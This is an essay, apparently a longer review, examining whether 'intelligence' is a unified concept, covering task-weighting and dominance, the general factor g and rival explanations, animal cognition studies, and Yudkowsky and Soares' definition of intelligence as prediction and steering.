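| System | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 70 |
| C | 95 | 85 |

Suppose arithmetic has a weight of *w* and translation a weight of 1 − *w*. A's total is 40 + 50*w* and B's is 70 − 20*w*, so A beats B only if arithmetic gets more than three sevenths of the weight. People who disagree about the importance of arithmetic can therefore disagree about whether A or B is better overall, and further testing won't settle the disagreement. System C beats both for every choice of *w*. This is an example of *dominance*, in which one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some. Any formula in which a better score on a task always raises the total will put C first.

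When one system dominates another, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. C leads A by 5 points if only arithmetic counts and by 45 if only translation does. So a claim that one system is more intelligent than another may be definite even when "twice as intelligent" has no meaning.

Alexander relies on comparisons like this one. He writes that GPT-6 is better than its 2019 ancestor, GPT-2, "in every way", and that the same process will produce GPT-7 and its successors. He admits that people and current AI systems are more like A and B, since each does better at some things, but he expects machines to keep improving until they pass us even at the things they are relatively bad at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their minds work differently from machines. This disagreement is about the future,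 so analysing the word "intelligence" can't settle it.

"In every way" also needs a charitable reading, since GPT-2 is better than any other system at reproducing GPT-2's mistakes. Alexander presumably means every task that anyone cares about, which brings human interests back into the comparison. But those interests affect only the choice of tasks. Once the tasks are chosen, it is a matter of fact whether one system does better than another on all of them.

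### Strength as a model

If an ordinary, fuzzy concept is good enough, then most of the objection is irrelevant. Alexander argued this three years before his quarrel with Pinker, in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). Concepts, he writes, are "bundles of useful correlations". Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he could lift heavier weights, beat her at wrestling, grip harder and so on. There are too many such claims to list, but people can use one word for all of them because they are mostly true or false together.

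Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and lose to him at lifting weights, and Alexander thinks it would be a mistake to insist that one of them is *objectively* stronger. He thinks it would also be a mistake to insist that either Einstein or Beethoven was objectively smarter, though Einstein was certainly smarter than a toddler.

He supports the analogy with two correlations. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, correlate at 0.72, and grip strength in the dominant and non-dominant hands correlates at 0.76. If the scores follow a bell curve, then of two students chosen at random, the one with the better verbal score will also have the better maths score about three times in four, compared with half the time if the scores were unrelated. For grip strength in the two hands, the chance is only a percentage point or two higher. The SAT correlation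 is therefore useful for prediction, but it still allows for many excellent writers who are poor at mathematics.

The comparison is imperfect because grip in the left and right hands is one task done twice. A closer counterpart to verbal and mathematical skill would be arm strength and leg strength. The SAT figure is arguably more impressive because the two tests are so different, but good schooling and test-taking skill raise scores on both, and Alexander lists these among the causes of the correlation.

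He also says what would make him give up such a concept. If arm strength did not correlate with grip strength, and neither correlated with winning fights, someone could fairly argue that "strength" was a worthless concept and that people should abandon it. This is useful because it turns a dispute about whether intelligence really exists into one about measurements. Boyd and Khalidi would both recognise the approach, which is to treat the abilities as a cluster and test whether they do in fact correlate.

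A correlation between abilities may hold among people and fail elsewhere. Alexander explains that people who are strong in one way tend to be strong in others because health, age and testosterone affect all the muscles, and arms and legs are parts of one body. None of this applies to machines. A forklift can lift more than Mike Tyson, but it can't box. Engineers can build lifting power without building anything else, so we can infer little about industrial equipment from the correlations that make "strength" a useful word for people.

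Skill at chess is some evidence of other skills in humans, but it was no evidence of them in the computer Deep Blue. Alexander mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, which puts him in about the top 1 per cent. He was therefore well above average at other puzzles too, though not the cleverest man in the world. In 1997 he lost a match to Deep Blue, which could do nothing but play chess and which Chilson and Schwitzgebel use as their standard case of narrow AI.

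Alexander doesn't think the correlations are peculiar to humans. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, he points out that humans do better than chimpanzees, cows or fish on both halves of the SAT. This example shows very little, because cows and fish score nothing on either half, so the test can't show whether a cow that is good at one thing tends to be good at another. His open letter has better evidence, from studies that gave animals and AI systems many different tasks. He reports that the AI systems that are best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. If that is right, recent language models are much more like people than like Deep Blue in this respect.

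The open letter also uses a 2017 spoof by Garfinkel and colleagues, which claimed to prove that machines could never be larger than humans because size isn't a single quantity. Some people are tall and thin, others are short and fat, and a snake may be many feet long but only inches high. Yet a cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person. Alexander concludes that words are ambiguous at the margins but still useful for extreme cases.

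The joke works because a cruise ship exceeds a person in length, breadth, height, weight and volume, a short list of measures that nobody would dispute. The list for intelligence is long and disputed. And someone can know that a ship is bigger than a person without knowing whether it floats. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* makes this complaint about podcast guests who explain superintelligence. They move from "better at a task" to "generally smarter", and then to "able to pursue a future of its own choosing", using one comparative adjective for all three claims.

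### Fire before chemistry

Another reply, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that nobody needs a definition of intelligence to talk about machines smarter than people. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains lets us invent agriculture and build particle accelerators, and they propose to use "intelligence" as a label for this phenomenon, which nobody yet understands well. People made fire before they knew the chemistry of combustion, and a forest fire can burn someone who can't define fire.

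*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the word "intelligence" to what a mind can do, especially how well it predicts and steers events, rather than to the processes inside it. If a machine did world-class science thousands of times faster than people, the book would allow someone to say it wasn't "truly intelligent", since its effects would be the same. The book's *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* says that intelligence does not fit on a single scale, but that people are still far ahead of chimpanzees.

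This doesn't satisfy Karpf, in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, a recorded conversation with Becker. Karpf thinks the book dismisses the problem of definition, and that writers who don't define their terms and test their limits end up with flimsy arguments. That is too strict as a general rule. People understood how dangerous fires were, and could put them out, long before Lavoisier explained combustion.

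The label "fire" worked well for campfires and forest fires, however, but failed when people extended it to an unfamiliar case that looked similar and worked differently. Before there was a good theory of combustion, people naturally counted the Sun as a fire. Nineteenth-century physicists calculated that the Sun would last only a few thousand years if it burned like a lump of coal. It shines by nuclear fusion and has lasted more than four billion. Rusting iron, which looks nothing like a fire, turned out to be a slow reaction with oxygen and so a close relative of burning. A machine that does some of what people do could, like the Sun, resemble the familiar cases but work differently.

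People also learned how fires spread by watching thousands of them, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on one comparison, between humans and chimpanzees, which differ in many ways. Humans have more neurons, longer childhoods, language and nimble hands, and they pass on what they learn. Humans fifty thousand years ago had brains much like ours but none of our later achievements. Alexander himself mentions that writing let people record "training data" for one another and so become smarter in a practical sense, perhaps without any rise in IQ. "Whatever separates us from chimpanzees" may therefore refer to several things. An AI system might acquire only one or two of them, and then nobody could infer its abilities from ours.

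Pinker made much the same point in 2022. He wrote that people won't understand AI clearly if they treat intelligence as "whatever we have more of than animals do" and then worry about a machine with much more of it.

He was answering an argument of Aaronson's that doesn't rely on a comparison with chimpanzees or on a principled definition of superintelligence, which Aaronson admits he doesn't have. Aaronson asks us to imagine an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in hours. Add similar copies of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, all working together, and almost anyone would call the result superintelligent. If so, whether engineers can build such a system is an engineering question, not a philosophical one.

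Pinker objects that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas. He considers Einstein's politics naive and says nobody would admire a machine for giving the same advice in seconds. He also argues that speed helps less than one might think, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching a thousand times faster still covers only a tiny fraction of them, and faster thinking doesn't shorten experiments. Aaronson replies that the imaginary AI is a copy of Einstein, so it already has his ability to find the right part of the space of theories, and has the extra speed as well.

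Aaronson has the stronger argument on the point at issue. The fast Einstein would do at least as well as the slow one at every intellectual task and finish sooner, so it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Some talk of superintelligence therefore has a definite meaning, and the sixth step is false if it means that all such talk is empty. Pinker's points about experiments bear on how much such a machine could achieve. He may also be right that AI isn't developing in that direction, but then we can learn little from the example about systems that don't resemble a fast Einstein.

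### Measurements that would decide it

The demand for a natural kind is a matter for philosophical argument, and both sides largely agree about the influence of custom. But more data can test the claim that nothing unified underlies the abilities. Under Alexander's condition, researchers can give many tasks to many individuals and see whether the correlations disappear. The results would mean most in groups unlike American students, such as children who spend little time at school, or species that live in very different ways. In Usenge, one locally valued skill had no correlation with abstract reasoning.

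For AI systems, the correlations depend heavily on which systems a researcher includes. Large language models trained on similar text may show strong correlations because of that shared training, while a sample that also includes chess programs and self-driving cars may show weak ones. A stricter test is whether a system's scores on ten kinds of task can be used to predict its score on an eleventh that its developers never trained it for. If they can, "intelligent" is projectible for systems of that type, whatever the underlying mechanism.

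Assessing the complaint about weights requires another measurement. One can rank the systems people want to compare under a wide range of plausible weights and count how often the order changes. If it rarely changes, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument still rules out exact scores but not most rankings.

A forecaster can test the claim that forecasts need a definition of intelligence by replacing "more intelligent than humans" with a list of things that machines will do, then checking whether the forecast still includes a reason to expect one machine to do them all. Usually the reason is that such abilities have occurred together before. Psychologists have been measuring how strongly these abilities correlate in people since 1904.

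## The general factor in human and animal test scores

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolboys' results in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their ability to tell notes apart by pitch. Every correlation was positive. Boys who did well in classics usually did well in French (0.83), and even boys who were better at telling notes apart tended to be better at mathematics (0.45). People who score above average on one mental test tend to score above average on the others, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, consider it perhaps the most replicated result in psychology.

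Spearman explained the pattern with a single general factor, *g*. If *g* is a real cause of good performance, then something unified underlies at least the abilities that tests measure, and the third step of the folk-concept objection is false for people.

### One factor from three tests

Suppose a large group of people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Write each score, in standard deviations from the average, as

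score = λ*g* + *s*

where *s* is whatever is peculiar to that test and λ, the test's *loading*, is its correlation with *g*. Two tests have only *g* in common, so the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. If the loadings are equal, λ² = 0.5 and λ is about 0.71. The share of a test's variance that *g* accounts for is also λ², or half. Real batteries give similar results, with *g* usually accounting for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance.

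Whenever all the correlations are positive, this calculation yields a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. Kovacs and Conway stress that this is a matter of algebra. So saying that *g* exists, in this statistical sense, adds nothing to saying that the tests all correlate positively. The model can hardly fail to fit three tests, because it has three loadings to fit three correlations. It can fail when there are more tests, and Spearman's original version did. For example, vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly than their loadings on *g* would predict. Psychologists now usually put broad abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability, between the tests and *g*.

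Critics have suspected that test makers create the positive manifold by throwing out tests that don't correlate with the rest. Research on working memory counts against this. In one task, people read sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each. The psychologists who designed such tasks didn't need them to correlate, but the tasks correlated anyway. The manifold doesn't include every skill that somebody counts as intelligence, however, since the Usenge children's skill with herbal remedies fell outside it.

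### Four causes for the same correlations

Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy. Later defenders proposed physical properties that might affect all thinking, such as the speed of mental operations (Arthur Jensen) or the efficiency of nerve transmission (Hans Eysenck). On any of these views, the three tests correlate because people differ in one quantity that helps with all of them.

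Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, used dice in 1916 to show that test scores can correlate without a single underlying quantity such as mental energy. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small independent elements, and each test uses 500 of them at random. Two tests will share about 250. If each score is the sum of the elements its test uses, and the elements vary equally, the correlation between the two tests is the number of elements they share divided by the number each uses, or about 250/500 = 0.5.

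Han van der Maas, a Dutch psychologist, and his colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2006. In their *mutualism* model, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. A child with a good vocabulary, for instance, can follow more of what a mathematics teacher says. Let K₁, K₂ and K₃ be the levels that vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation would reach without help, and suppose these levels are unrelated and have equal variance. Suppose also that each ability settles at its own K plus a fifth of the final level of each of the other two. Solving the equations gives a vocabulary level proportional to 4K₁ + K₂ + K₃ and an arithmetic level proportional to K₁ + 4K₂ + K₃. In units of the variance of each K, these two expressions have a covariance of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and a variance of 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 each, so the correlation is again 0.5.

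Kovacs and Conway's explanation resembles Thomson's, but it replaces his anonymous elements with processes that psychologists have studied separately. Answering a test item takes some processes specific to its subject matter, such as verbal ones, and some *executive* processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a tempting wrong answer. Many different tests need executive processes, but no single process has to be involved in all of them. For example, ignoring the specific processes, vocabulary might depend on executive processes A and B, arithmetic on B and C, and mental rotation on C and A. If each score is the sum of two independent, equally variable processes, each pair of tests shares half of what it depends on and correlates at 0.5, though no process is common to all three. Burgoyne (2022) adds that verbal tests form their own cluster because they also share verbal processes.

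In Kovacs and Conway's model, a strength in one process can make up for a weakness in another within the same domain, but a person must succeed in every domain that a test item involves. The model therefore multiplies the probabilities of success in each domain. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of managing the verbal part of an item and a 50 per cent chance of managing the executive part has a 45 per cent chance of getting it right. Perfect verbal skill would raise this only to 50 per cent.

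### Evidence that could separate them

More correlations of the same sort won't settle the matter. Bartholomew and colleagues proved in 2009 that no statistical method can distinguish Thomson's model from one with a general factor. But the four explanations make different predictions about brain damage, growing up and the kinds of mistake people make.

Damage to one area of the brain can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, while damage to another does the reverse. This would be impossible if people solved both kinds of problem with the same ability. It also counts against Thomson's theory, in which the elements are scattered at random through the brain, so that any injury should do general harm. It is less of a problem for the view that *g* reflects a shared physical property. Defenders of *g* can say that good nerve fibres help every part of the brain, including the parts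 that an injury spares. But Kovacs and Conway report that the integrity of the brain's white matter, one of the better candidates for such a property, explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in *g*.

The psychologist John Duncan produced some of the best evidence for the importance of executive processes. His subjects watched two streams of letters and digits and read aloud the letters in one of them until a plus or minus sign told them which side to watch next. Some people ignored the sign, even though they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. This was almost universal among people who scored more than one standard deviation below average on a test of *fluid reasoning*, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. It was very rare among people who scored above average. When the experimenters pointed out each error, the people who had ignored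 the sign performed normally.

Fluid reasoning is almost impossible to distinguish from *g* statistically. Kovacs and Conway (2019) note that it is also the broad ability that best predicts the others. They take this to mean that tests using new problems measure the executive processes and little else. A defender of *g* can accept the same figures and say that fluid reasoning is general intelligence.

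The multiplication in the model also explains the old finding that tests correlate more strongly among people of low ability than among people of high ability. When executive failures are common in a group, its members fail verbal and spatial items for the same reasons, but specific skills decide the result when such failures are rare. There would be no reason to expect this difference if a single quantity helped everyone equally.

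Some of the evidence that Kovacs and Conway cite is weaker. Very simple tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, correlate with *g* at no more than about 0.3 and reportedly not at all with one another. Kovacs and Conway take this as a sign of many independent sources. But two tasks that each load at 0.3 on a single factor should correlate at only 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which a small study could easily miss.

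Mutualism predicts that progress in one ability speeds up progress in others. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found something like this in 2017, when they tested 785 people aged 14 to 25 twice. Those with better vocabularies at the start improved more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better improved more in vocabulary. But practicing one mental skill seldom improves unrelated ones much, which is Kovacs and Conway's main doubt about the model. They suggest that mutualism may explain how narrow skills combine into broad abilities better than it explains why the broad abilities correlate.

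Of the proposed explanations for the correlations between test scores, the evidence is strongest against a single ability that people use on every test. It doesn't show which of the other explanations is right, and several may be partly right. But even if no single thing underlies the correlations, they don't come from our habit of grouping unrelated abilities under one word. Overlapping mental processes, or abilities that help each other develop, would still be causes, and on Khalidi's account a natural kind needs only causally connected properties.

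### A factor that nobody has inside them

*g* summarises how people's scores vary together, so nobody can find it by testing one person. This makes it different from horsepower, to which Pinker compared it, because an engineer can measure a car's horsepower by testing that car alone. As Kovacs and Conway put it, the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities and limits but would not have *g*. The same is true of a machine that nobody compares with others.

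Their example of colour vision shows how a necessary ability can be missing from a factor. Some reasoning puzzles use coloured triangles, and nobody can solve them without telling the colours apart. In an ordinary group almost everyone can do this, so colour vision explains none of the differences in scores. If the group also includes people with varying degrees of colour blindness, colour vision may explain a large part of the differences. The factor therefore changes with the group tested, even though the puzzle and the thinking it requires stay the same.

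We can infer from the positive manifold that if John's vocabulary is better than most people's, he is probably better than most at mental rotation too, but not that he used the same general ability on both tests. Jensen, one of the leading defenders of *g*, agreed that *g* isn't a mental process, and wrote that one can discover a process by observing one person but a factor only by observing several.

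An IQ score also describes where a person stands relative to a reference group. Test makers set the group's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average. It doesn't mean that the person has twice as much of anything as someone who scores 65.

### Serpico's case against the kind

In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?* (2018), the philosopher Davide Serpico argues that general intelligence, as psychometrics and behavioural genetics conceive it, doesn't correspond to a natural division in the mind. He first separates three things that researchers often conflate: IQ, which is a score; *g*, which is both a statistical summary of scores and an ability that some psychologists posit to explain them; and intelligence itself. He criticises the model that emerged when geneticists adopted the psychologists' measures. Its supporters describe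 intelligence as one general ability that everyone has to some degree, like height, and that depends on many genes with small, additive effects.

Serpico thinks this model rests on *folk essentialism*, the prescientific habit of explaining the traits of living things by an inner nature fixed before birth. He sees this habit in how people interpret heritability. Geneticists estimate the heritability of IQ at 50 to 80 per cent, which means that genetic differences account for that share of the *variation* in some population. It doesn't mean that 80 per cent of a person's intelligence comes from her genes. Genes make people grow two arms, but if everyone with one arm had lost the other in a war, the heritability of having two arms would be zero. Serpico argues that genes and upbringing interact in development, and that researchers who treat them as separate, additive contributions have mistaken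 a convenient assumption of their method for a fact.

He finds a more traditional essentialism in the search for particular genes "for" intelligence. Such a search makes sense for phenylketonuria, a metabolic disorder in which one faulty gene, together with a normal diet, leads to intellectual disability. But most low scores have no such single cause. Birth complications, malnutrition, head injuries and poor schooling can all lower a score, and none is necessary for a low score.

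Serpico then tries to defend intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster. The properties are scores on the various subtests, the mental processes behind them and perhaps some biological features, and *g* is the mechanism that keeps them together. An advantage of this account is that it allows two people with an IQ of 85 to have quite different strengths and to have reached that score by different routes, because no single property is essential.

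He objects to the rescue because nobody has shown that *g* is a mechanism. The correlations need an explanation, and cognitive scientists disagree about whether any general ability produces them. If none does, he says, IQ is only a set of properties, not a cluster. He therefore prefers to split intelligence into specific processes, such as working memory, and look for the genes and brain areas behind each. By analogy, biologists who want to know why some animals escape predators would do better to study particular traits than to look for genes for "escape velocity". He concludes that psychologists needn't treat intelligence as a kind in any sense.

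The criticism of heritability is sound, but it applies to how people interpret the figures, and someone can believe in *g* without making those mistakes. Even if there is no general ability, it doesn't follow that intelligence is "a mere set" of abilities. Serpico himself reports that Boyd allowed the mechanism that holds a kind's properties together to consist of several causes, and did not require it to lie beneath those properties. Abilities that help one another to grow, as in van der Maas's model, fit that description well. Serpico has shown that *g* is probably not the mechanism, but there are other candidates.

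His analogy also supports his opponents a little. A biologist who knows how fast each gazelle runs can predict fairly well which ones the cheetahs will catch, even if there are no genes for escape velocity as such.

### What the scores predict

Linda Gottfredson, an American sociologist who defends *g*, relies on prediction in her reply to Kovacs and Conway. She says that no defender of *g* ever claimed it was a single process or place in the brain. She argues that however complicated the brain's workings are, a person responds to a test or a job as a unit, and that *g* behaves as one dimension at that level, which she considers the level that matters. In her view, *g* accounts for nearly all of the predictive power for success at school, at work and in looking after one's health, and more specific abilities add little.

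The figures for school support her best. In 2015, Bettina Roth and colleagues pooled 240 samples with more than 100,000 pupils and estimated the correlation between intelligence and school grades at 0.54. By the method used earlier for the SAT, the more intelligent of two random pupils would have the better grades about two times in three. In 2007, Ian Deary and colleagues reported that *g* at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor in national exam results at 16 in a study of more than 70,000 English children.

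Estimates of the correlation between general mental ability and job performance have fallen a great deal. For years personnel psychologists quoted a figure of 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had made excessive statistical corrections, and put it at 0.31, below their figure of 0.42 for structured interviews. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues, using only studies from this century, put it at 0.22. At 0.22, the abler of two randomly chosen workers does the job better about 57 times in 100. This is still useful to a firm that hires thousands of people, but Gottfredson's claim that *g* has unrivalled power looks too strong for jobs.

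Some critics call the prediction of school grades from intelligence tests circular. Serpico (2018), in *A Philosophical Analysis of General Intelligence*, cites the psychologists Jack Naglieri and J. P. Das, who point out that intelligence tests closely resemble school tests. A child with poor schooling will do badly on both. That resemblance doesn't explain why the scores also predict how long people live. Catherine Calvin and colleagues pooled studies of about a million people in 2011 and found that each additional standard deviation in a test taken in youth was associated with a 24 per cent lower risk of death during follow-up. Childhood illness or poverty may account for part of that association.

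This evidence does not show that *g* is a cause. A credit score predicts who will default on a loan, but nobody thinks it is a thing inside the borrower. Still, prediction matters more to the objection than Serpico's argument allows, because scores on tests of word meanings and patterns help predict mortality, which makes them projectible to some degree.

*g* cannot fully explain even test scores. Over the twentieth century, scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract patterns, rose by as much as 15 IQ points a generation, while children's scores in vocabulary and arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. James Flynn, for whom the rise is named, attributed much of it to schooling and modern life, which accustomed people to reasoning about abstract symbols. Some defenders of *g* reply that these gains are not gains in *g*, because they aren't largest on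 the tests with the highest *g* loadings. Flynn answered that gains can matter without reflecting a general factor. A basketball team that practises only simple shots can beat an evenly matched rival by ten points, even though its gains have nothing to do with any general factor in basketball.

### "What the tests test"

If *g* is useful for prediction but has no single cause, one can treat it as a score and stop asking what underlies it. The American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. He meant this as a starting point for research, to be revised as psychologists learned more. Psychology teachers have long presented it as a silly remark, and as an operational definition it has the usual fault of leaving no room for the tests to be wrong.

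Van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom defended the dictum in a 2014 article, "Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously". They contrast two ways a number can relate to the measurements behind it. A thermometer's reading *reflects* a temperature that exists independently of the thermometer, and different thermometers can measure the same temperature. The Dow Jones index is *formed* from share prices. The index doesn't cause those prices to rise, and an index of different shares would be a different index. IQ is like a thermometer reading if Spearman was right. But if mutualism or Thomson's model is right, IQ is an index and nothing separate exists for it to measure, so intelligence in this sense is whatever the tests measure.

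It follows that looking for a gene or a brain area for *g* is as pointless as looking for one for health in general, although working memory may well have both. It also follows that psychologists choose a test's contents on practical grounds, such as how well the test predicts success at school. The three authors accept that a test might even include the number of books a person owns, if books help abilities to grow.

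This seems to concede the other half of the third step, that there is no natural way to weight the abilities. For people, though, the choice of tests matters less than one might expect. Suppose that all mental tests correlate at 0.5, and two psychologists each make up a battery of ten, with no test in common. The correlation between their totals is

(100 × 0.5) / (10 + 90 × 0.5) = 50/55 ≈ 0.91

so they will rank people in nearly the same order. Gottfredson treats the agreement between different batteries as "surely a biological fact" about *g*. The calculation uses only the correlations, and the result would be the same whichever of the four explanations were true. It does mean that Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint about arbitrary weights has little practical force against ordinary intelligence tests. If the tests correlated at only 0.05, the two totals would correlate at about 0.34,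 and the choice of tests would matter very much.

### Mice, magpies and primates

Schooling can't explain correlations between animals' test scores, and those tests aren't designed to predict exam results. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way around and avoiding unpleasant stimuli. A single dimension accounted for 38 per cent of the variance in their performance. In 2018, Benjamin Ashton and colleagues reported that a single dimension accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance among wild Australian magpies that had attempted four tasks. Magpies from larger groups did better, which suggests that social life helps these abilities develop.

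In 2010, Esther Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor in chimpanzees, but in 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues found one using much the same battery of tasks.

In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik judged the studies of rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence. But they warned that a statistical factor needs further validation before anyone interprets it as general intelligence, especially in primates. For instance, a bold or hungry animal may do better at every task that offers food, regardless of how well it reasons.

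Later work has made the case look weaker. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of only 0.185. Percentages like Matzel's can make such a low correlation look higher. They usually give the share of variance captured by the best single weighted total of the scores. If five tasks all correlate at 0.185, that share is (1 + 4 × 0.185)/5, or about 35 per cent. With five unrelated tasks it would still be 20 per cent, and somewhat more in a small sample, because chance correlations inflate it. In many species, then, animals that do well on one task probably tend to do well on others, but this tendency is much weaker than in people.

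Comparisons between species give a stronger result. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland counted published reports of behaviour such as tool use, innovation, learning from others and deception in 62 primate species. In 2011 they found that one factor accounted for about 65 per cent of the variance, and that species with larger brains tended to score higher on it. This gives some support to Alexander's claim that the correlations aren't unique to humans.

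A general factor found across species needn't have the same cause as one found within a species, and either can exist without the other. Tool use and social learning may go together across species because they evolved together over millions of years, while the chimpanzees in a single troop differ mainly because of their upbringing, health and temperament. The primates in the comparison are also related and have similarly organised brains, and Reader and his colleagues counted behaviours that primatologists find impressive. To include Becker's echolocating bat, someone would have to decide whether to count hunting by sound in the dark as one of those behaviours.

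## Stipulated definitions of intelligence

A researcher who can't tell whether a bat's hunting counts as intelligent behaviour can settle the question by stipulating what she will mean by "intelligence". Her readers then hold her to that definition. Physicists did this with "work", which they use for force multiplied by distance. A porter who stands still with a heavy suitcase does no work in their sense, and nobody thinks this is a problem for physics. Someone who replies to the folk-concept objection in this way can grant that the everyday word marks no division in nature but deny that this matters.

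### The work of prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate a definition of intelligence in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They define it as two kinds of work, prediction and steering. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, such as a blue sky outside the window or the next word on a page. Steering is acting to bring about one outcome rather than another.

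Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by what it does, much as a physicist might define an engine. She might give a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel as examples, and a rock as something that isn't one. If pressed for a definition, she might say that an engine turns some other form of energy into motion. She leaves out what is inside because a rocket and a hamster's muscles have almost no parts in common. Similarly, the stock market predicts share prices better than nearly any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate more reliably than any person. Neither has much in common internally with the other or with a brain, but all three predict, steer or do both.

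Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist on the word "intelligence", and they don't object if others define it differently in other contexts. But elsewhere on the same website they use it as a label for whatever separates us from chimpanzees. Unlike with their own definition, they could be wrong about what that is, as a chemist could be wrong about what gold is. The label and the definition could also refer to different things, because a stock market does some predicting but has nothing to do with the difference between people and chimpanzees.

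### How to score a forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there is an objective way to measure prediction. Suppose the sky is blue on eight mornings in ten and grey on the other two, and a forecaster states a probability for each colour before she looks out. The simplest rule would pay her the probability she gave to the colour she then sees. Under this rule, exaggeration pays. If she says 80 per cent blue and 20 per cent grey, she earns an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she claims to be certain of blue, she earns 1 on eight mornings in ten and nothing on the others, an average of 0.8. (Yudkowsky and Soares give the honest average as 0.64, which leaves out what she earns on grey mornings.)

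Her score under the logarithmic rule is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Logarithms of numbers below 1 are negative, so the best possible score is zero.

| Stated probability of blue | Score if blue | Score if grey | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.51 | −0.92 | −0.59 |
| 80% | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.50 |
| 95% | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.64 |
| 100% | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

She now does best by stating the true frequency. Some other rules also reward honesty, but only the logarithmic rule gives her the same total whether she answers one big question or several small ones. If she gives 80 per cent to blue, and 75 per cent to dry ground on a blue morning, she gives 60 per cent to blue and dry together. Her scores on the two small questions, −0.22 and −0.29, add up to −0.51, which is her score on the big one. AI developers use the same rule to train models to predict.

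Yudkowsky and Soares expect minds that start with the same information to converge on the same forecasts as they improve, because there is only one reality to check forecasts against. For example, any system that gets good at predicting the view from a webcam will forecast a blue, grey or dark sky.

The score is objective for a given list of questions, but someone has to choose the questions. Suppose Ana always assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the weather that occurs and 50 per cent to the candidate who wins an election, while Ben assigns 80 and 70 per cent. On one question of each type, Ben wins with −0.58 to Ana's −0.80. On ten questions about the weather and one about an election, Ana wins with −1.75 to Ben's −2.59. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of questions, as it depended on the choice of weights in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's imagined scale, and using a logarithm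 doesn't remove that dependence.

### Steering and its free parameter

Scoring steering requires specifying a goal first. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza on the table means that Bob steered well and Alice steered badly. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares call the goal a free parameter, meaning that the rest of the theory leaves it open.

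They support this with a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much it is worth. (Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, and the statistician Leonard Savage later derived both.) Aesop's fox is an example of waste. He leaps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides that they were sour. If a rabbit then offers to fetch them for almost nothing and the fox refuses, the fox has wasted either his leaps or the chance to get the grapes for almost nothing. Evidence can correct the fox's beliefs about the grapes, but the theorem sets no limit on what he may want.

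Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that more data and computing power may correct an AI system's mistaken forecasts but won't correct a goal that people dislike. Developers score accuracy, they argue, but nobody has a comparable score for whether a system is steering where people want it to go.

An agent's skill at achieving goals is partly separable from which goals it has. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that the two can be separated very far. In a talk at a workshop reported in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she counts it as a fallacy to characterise intelligence "purely", without the limitations, biases, strategies and goals of a particular kind of agent. Human learning depends on curiosity, on watching where other people look and on aims such as cooperation and imitation. These examples support the claim that people became intelligent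 partly because of what they want, but they don't settle whether a machine with different goals could acquire the same skills.

A definition of this type doesn't commit anyone to a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject such a scale, yet they define intelligence in nearly the same way. They mean their definition to cover both accumulated knowledge and the ability to handle new problems, and they think any weighting of even these two against each other would be arbitrary. Since two pairs of authors can start from almost the same definition and give such different weight to the gap between people and machines, any ranking of minds has to come from evidence about which abilities go together.

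### A change of subject

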